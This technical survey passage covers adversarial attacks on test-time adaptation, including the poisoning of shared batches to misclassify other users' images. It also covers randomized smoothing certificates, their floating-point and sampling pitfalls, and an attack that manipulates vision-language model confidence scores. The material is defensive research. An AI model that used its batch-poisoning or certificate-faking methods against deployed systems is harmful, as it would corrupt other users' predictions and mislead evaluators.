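If a value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across ordinary images, and an attacker who controls 5% of the batch raises it by 4 on those images, the batch mean becomes 0.2 and the standard deviation about 1.33. A value of 1 on an ordinary image is then normalized to 0.60, and a value of −1 to −0.90, although the attacker changed neither image. The same thing can happen to thousands of values in every layer. The weight update then uses these distorted values and can add to the damage.

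The attacker's problem again has two levels, but the victim's image x_v stays fixed and the attacker changes only their own images, x_A:

max over x_A of L(Γ(F, D, x_A ∪ x_other), x_v, y_v),

where x_other stands for everyone else's images, including the victim's. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this risk, since it asks only what happens to the images that the attacker perturbs.

Wu and others demonstrated such an attack, called DIA, in 2023. It assumes white-box access and can either cause errors across the batch or push a chosen class toward a wrong label. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) removes the assumption that the attacker knows the correct labels of the test images. Its attack is nearly as effective as those that use labels and sometimes more so, causing an error rate more than 4% higher on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise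 and other corruptions. The paper also found existing defenses almost ineffective.

### A targeted attack from May 2026

Pushing a whole class toward one label is easy to notice because that label becomes very common. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an attack that redirects only images with a chosen trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, and tries to leave all other predictions unchanged. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images.

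To prepare the attack, Nguyen and Nguyen repeatedly split the attacker's own images into three groups that play the victims, the malicious images and the bystanders. They then adjust the malicious images, within a budget of 16/255, to pursue two goals:

- The model should assign the target label to the victims, which carry the trigger.
- Its predictions for the bystanders should stay close to what they would be without the attack.

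The gradients for these goals conflicted in 99.9% of steps, much as they do in attacks on a classifier and its detector. Adding the two losses gave a success rate of 38%. Nguyen and Nguyen instead kept each step close to the gradient for the first goal and allowed only limited movement toward the second, which raised the success rate to 91%.

Across five adaptation methods, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of triggered images on CIFAR-10-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Without the malicious images, the trigger produced the target label in at most 4% of cases. The attack hardly changed the overall mix of predicted labels, so an operator without the correct labels would have little sign of it. It only works if the attacker's images and the victim's are in the same batch and someone has placed the trigger on the victim's image.

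### Proposed remedies

**Filtering uncertain inputs.** Some adaptation methods learn only from images on which the model is confident. This filter didn't stop Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, because the model was more confident on the malicious images than on ordinary ones.

MedBN computes batch statistics from medians instead of means, because a few extreme values can't move a median far. In the example above, the median would shift by about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for the mean. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. They computed the malicious images on the original network with ordinary batch normalization, which avoids the median's nearly useless gradient, and the images also fooled the network using MedBN.

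**Averaging the weights over time** slows the updates, so a single batch has less influence. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%, the best result of the three. But when the attackers also blurred, cropped or flipped their malicious images, the rate rose to 41%, even though they hadn't optimized the attack against weight averaging.

**Combining several views.** Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, present SAFER, a method that makes several randomly altered copies of each image, all smoothed in some way. SAFER compares the features of the copies and the original, discards the version that agrees least with the rest, and uses a weighted average of the predictions for the remaining versions both to produce its output and to update the model. Koziak and Guo report that it makes several adaptation methods more robust.

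Koziak and Guo tested SAFER only with PGD images prepared in advance on another model, so the attacker never took SAFER's random copies into account. An adaptive attacker could average gradients over them with EOT, and could use smooth perturbations that survive blurring, like those that defeated DiffPure. The agreement score is also an average over the whole batch, so a few malicious images in a mostly clean batch may hardly affect which version SAFER discards.

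A system can prevent this attack completely by never letting one user's inputs influence another's answers. It could adapt separately for each user, computing batch statistics from that user's images alone, but it would then have less data to learn from. If a design shares batches between users, an evaluator should vary the number of malicious images and measure accuracy on the images the attacker has not modified.

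## Comparing heuristic randomness with certified smoothing

Attacks can show that a defense is weak, but they can't prove that it is robust. Randomized smoothing is a random defense that comes with such a proof. The version in general use comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a network f, and returns the most common answer:

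g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the noise's standard deviation on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Designers usually train f on noisy images, because an ordinary network classifies them badly.

### The certificate and its proof

Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

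R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

For two classes, the argument goes as follows:

1. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around it. If an attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ.
2. All we know about f is that it errs on at most a share 1 − p of the original cloud. The worst possible f would make those errors where the moved cloud is dense and the original one is thin. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that region lies beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
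3. This worst f still answers correctly on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the moved cloud.
4. That share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Since the second step covers every possible f, the result doesn't depend on the network's design, its gradients or what the attacker knows about it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any longer perturbation, some f with the same p would change its answer.

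### Predicting and certifying from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so a smoothed system has to estimate it. To predict a label, it takes these steps:

1. Classify n noisy copies and count the votes for the two leading classes.
2. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those votes so unevenly. If it could, abstain.
3. Otherwise, return the leading class.

The test's threshold α limits the probability of returning a class other than g(x). With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and votes for only two classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

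Certifying a prediction takes many more copies:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often f gives that class. Using new copies keeps the first choice from biasing the count.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p, which exceeds the true probability at most a share α of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

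Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that get the correct class and a radius of at least r.

Even if all n copies agree, p can't exceed α^(1/n), so the number of copies limits the radius. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
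| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

The certificate applies to g, which a system with few copies only approximates. In the earlier example with a radius of 1.16, a perturbation of length 1.1 could lower the correct class's vote share to 55%. g would still be correct, but a system using 100 copies would abstain about 99% of the time. With α = 0.001 and fresh noise on each try, the guarantee also allows up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 tries.

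### From an ℓ2 radius to a pixel budget

Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of

√3072 × 8/255 = 1.74.

A certificate with that radius therefore covers the whole ℓ∞ budget. With σ = 0.5, it requires p to be at least 0.99975, so the network can misclassify only about one noisy copy in 4,000. Certifying that value of p takes at least 27,000 copies, even if the network gives them all the same label. With σ = 1, p only has to reach 0.96, but the network has to classify images with twice as much noise.

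The conversion is stricter than necessary because an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 allows changes that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids, such as changing one pixel value from 0 to 1. A smoothed classifier may therefore be more robust at 8/255 than its certificate indicates.

On a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, a perturbation within the smaller budget of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 6.09. Smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that other researchers have proved that a large family of noise distributions can't avoid this growth with the square root of the number of pixel values. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images stay recognizable under more noise, which partly compensates. But their ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images was only 44% at σ = 1, compared with 67%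 at σ = 0.25.

### What heuristic noise lacks

Random resizing and padding provides no certified radius. It can produce 12,528 versions of an image, but the versions of the original and the attacked image generally have no picture in common. A network could therefore classify every version of the original correctly and still misclassify every version of the attacked image. Gaussian noise makes the two sets overlap. With σ = 0.5, the noise distributions around two images 0.5 apart share 62% of their probability, so the network's votes on noisy copies of one image limit how much its votes on the other can differ.

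*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines a smoothing guarantee for general noise distributions, not just Gaussian ones, using a measure of the distance between the distributions before and after an attack. The designer has to know the distributions well enough to calculate that distance.

The certificate also requires a decision based on many draws. DiffPure begins by adding Gaussian noise, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows f to be random, so a majority vote over many DiffPure runs could have a certificate. But DiffPure normally uses only one run, which has no such guarantee. Its noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17, so even 100,000 runs that all agreed would certify a radius of only about 0.6. At the 10.56 seconds per image that Nie and colleagues measured, doing those runs one at a time would take 12 days for a single image.

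RobustBench gives Cohen and colleagues' method as its example of a random defense exempt from its rules. No attack, however strong, can beat a valid certificate.

### Smoothing without a certificate

Adding Gaussian noise and averaging isn't enough if the attack exceeds the certified radius. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) attacks systems that answer questions about images and accept an answer only when an internal confidence score is high. The attack changes the image by at most 8/255 and leaves the answer the same, but it lowers the score for correct answers and raises it for wrong ones.

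Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. They smoothed the score, then compared perturbations computed without the smoothing with perturbations computed through it using EOT:

| Model and question set | Noise σ | No attack | Transferred attack | EOT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, GQA | 0.08 | 0.836 | 0.728 | 0.176 |
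| LLaVA, GQA | 0.16 | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
| LLaVA, POPE | 0.16 | 0.671 | 0.637 | 0.123 |
| InternVL, GQA | 0.16 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.175 |

Smoothing at σ = 0.16 made little difference under the EOT attack, although testing with only the transferred attack would have suggested that it nearly solved the problem. For LLaVA on GQA, the attacked score was 0.143 without smoothing and 0.200 with it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran the EOT attack on only two of their four models and didn't extend the conclusion to the others.

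Noise with σ = 0.16 can certify a label within an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.61, even with 100,000 noisy copies. Changing every pixel value in a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 12.2, so a successful attack of that size would not contradict the smoothing theorem.

### Ways to lose the guarantee

Using few noisy copies of the input is safe as long as the system calculates a confidence bound on p, the probability of the top class. If it instead treats the observed share of votes as p, ten copies that all agree give p = 1 and an infinite radius, although the correct bound gives a radius close to zero.

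A sound certificate can also look broken when the system uses too few samples. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for rounding errors that would let an attack succeed inside a certified radius. They smoothed a small network that classifies handwritten digits as zero or one, with an α of 0.1%. At the highest noise level, their attack succeeded on 21.1% of certified images when the system used 100 noisy copies and on 4.8% when it used 10,000.

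Rounding errors don't shrink when a system uses more copies, so sampling error probably explains most of these successes. The attack tried 1,000 slightly different images near the edge of the radius and counted any change of answer as a success. The system returned the most common class without applying the abstention test. If the correct class has a true share of 60%, a vote among 100 copies goes wrong about 2% of the time, so 1,000 tries will almost certainly produce at least one error.

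Jin and colleagues found true rounding violations for linear classifiers, which have exact certificates without sampling. The violations can be tiny, with one perturbation only about 10⁻¹³ shorter than the certified radius of 333.6.

The smoothing proof treats pixel values as real numbers, but computers round them. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a one-pixel classifier that exploits this rounding. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result exactly equals the original input. Noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test essentially every time, compared with 46% of the time for noisy copies of 0.

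With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away. In real arithmetic the two noise distributions overlap heavily, but rounding leaves patterns that show which distribution a number came from.

Voráček and Hein showed that the trick also works on images. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every one of those images had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warned that a company could use such a construction to fake certificates on a known test set.

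The fix rounds every noisy pixel to a whole brightness level. It draws those levels directly from random integers, with exactly calculated probabilities, so no uncontrolled rounding remains. On the one-pixel example, the corrected certificate is 0.6, safely below 0.82. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so rounding seems to matter mainly for models built to exploit it.

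The correction raised certification time from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image when Voráček and Hein used the same noise for all images. When they didn't, certification took 31.7 seconds per image. Reusing noise is acceptable in a test whose images are fixed before the noise is drawn, but in a deployed system, an attacker who learned the noise could optimize an image against it.

### Denoised smoothing

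A network trained on noisy images loses accuracy, and each noise level needs its own network. Denoised smoothing instead removes the noise and then applies an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. To match the smoothing noise to the model's own noise schedule, they chose the time at which

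σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t,

where α_t is the share of the image's variance that the diffusion model keeps at time t. They scaled the noisy image by √α_t and ran one denoising step, which jumps straight to an estimate of the clean image. A single step needs far less computation than many noisy steps like DiffPure's. It also gave more accurate classifications, probably because the repeated noise destroys information.

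On ImageNet, the percentage of images certified at each ℓ2 radius was:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The gain is largest at small radii, where the denoiser has less noise to remove. The version certified at 0.5 also had 82.8% accuracy on clean images. Part of the improvement comes from larger models and extra training data, which most earlier methods did not use.

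With a fine-tuned classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, slightly above the earlier best of 63.4%, and 35.5% at a radius of 1.0, below the earlier best of 39.8%. Their system processed 825 noisy copies per second on one A100 GPU, so certifying an image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. Cohen and colleagues' smaller network took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. An ImageNet prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

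### Certified defenses that adapt to the input

Some images stay recognizable under heavy noise and others don't, so a defender might want to choose σ separately for each one. The proof fails if it doesn't account for these changes in σ. Suppose the system uses σ = 1 for an image and certifies a radius of 2. If an attacker moves the image by 1 and the system then uses σ = 0.25, the certificate doesn't apply to the new answer because it covers only the σ = 1 classifier. Lyu and colleagues noted that several earlier methods failed to account for this.

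Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid it by certifying the choice of σ as well. One smoothed network picks the noise level and certifies that its choice stays the same within a radius R_σ. Another uses that noise level to classify the image, with a certified radius R_c. The final certificate is

R = min(R_σ, R_c),

and the two error rates add up, so each procedure uses half of the permitted α. An image close to the point where the first network would switch noise levels gets only a small certificate.

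Sun and colleagues trained the first network by certifying each training image at several noise levels and labeling it with the level that gave the largest radius. Their method improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over earlier noise-adapting methods by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These are relative gains, so an increase of 20% would raise an accuracy of 40% to 48%. The method takes about 60% more computation at inference than standard smoothing.

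Lyu and colleagues certify a different kind of adaptation, in which a first look at the noisy image decides which pixels matter. A network uses that look to produce a mask, and the system then adds new noise to the masked image and classifies a combination of the two. If the two steps use noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certificate is the same as for a single step with a σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

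Two noisy looks at an input, each with σ = 0.71, provide the same guarantee as one with σ = 0.5, even though the second look depends on the result of the first. The proof uses differential privacy, which studies how much noisy outputs reveal about an input.

Masking helps against ℓ∞ attacks because the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. If the mask keeps a tenth of the pixels, the ℓ2 norm of the largest possible change falls by a factor of 3.2, so the second step needs 3.2 times less noise for the same protection.

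The benefit of masking depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. When the task was to classify whether a person's mouth was slightly open, masking raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004, about 1/255. On ImageNet, masking raised certified accuracy only from 48.9% to 50.5%, at a budget one sixteenth of the usual 4/255. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds with masking and 12 without.

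Lyu and colleagues suggested that extensions of their theory might eventually cover purification and defenses that optimize during inference. Those defenses would have to add enough noise at each step to limit an attacker's influence on the next step, and most current designs don't add that much.

### Certificates without sampling

Other certified methods don't use randomness. *LipNeXt* (2026) limits a network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input, and extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. If the top class leads the runner-up by m, and that lead can change by at most L per unit of distance in the input, the prediction is certified within a radius of m/L.

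With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies in agreement, reducing the share of smoothing certificates that may be false (α) from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it. This is a smaller penalty than the paper suggests when it argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a small share of its certificates may be false and lowering that share requires many more copies. The thousands of network runs needed for each certificate are a more serious disadvantage.

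### Proved and measured accuracy at the same budget

To cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74. Voráček and Hein tested a smoothed network with σ = 1 that had 51.2% accuracy on clean images. Its certified accuracy was 18.2% at a radius of 1.5 and 11.2% at 2.0, so its certified accuracy at 1.74 is between the two. The best adversarially trained network in RobustBench's documentation has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ budget.

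Newer smoothing methods may do somewhat better, but they can't close this gap. None of the CIFAR-10 methods that Carlini and colleagues compared achieved a certified accuracy above 39.8% at a radius of 1.0, and certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

However, the 73.71% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the 11% to 18% is a lower bound for a different network, whose true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be much higher. Attacking the smoothed network with EOT through the noise would give an upper bound for it too.

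A weak attack can make even this comparison misleading. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that its smoothed detector's accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than its certified accuracy, and concludes that certifying with 200 samples gives a conservative bound. The small sample does limit the certified radius, but the attack came from a different model and didn't target the smoothing. The paper also notes that accuracy under attack counts only inputs the detector had initially classified correctly, while certified accuracy counts all inputs.

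Certificates look much better at small ℓ2 budgets. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified an accuracy of 65.5%, and no future attack within that budget can push the smoothed classifier below this figure, apart from a small sampling error. In Croce and colleagues' tests, the robust static model behind SODEF had a measured accuracy of 59.1% at the same budget, which is an upper bound on its true accuracy under attack. That model may not have been the strongest available against ℓ2 attacks.
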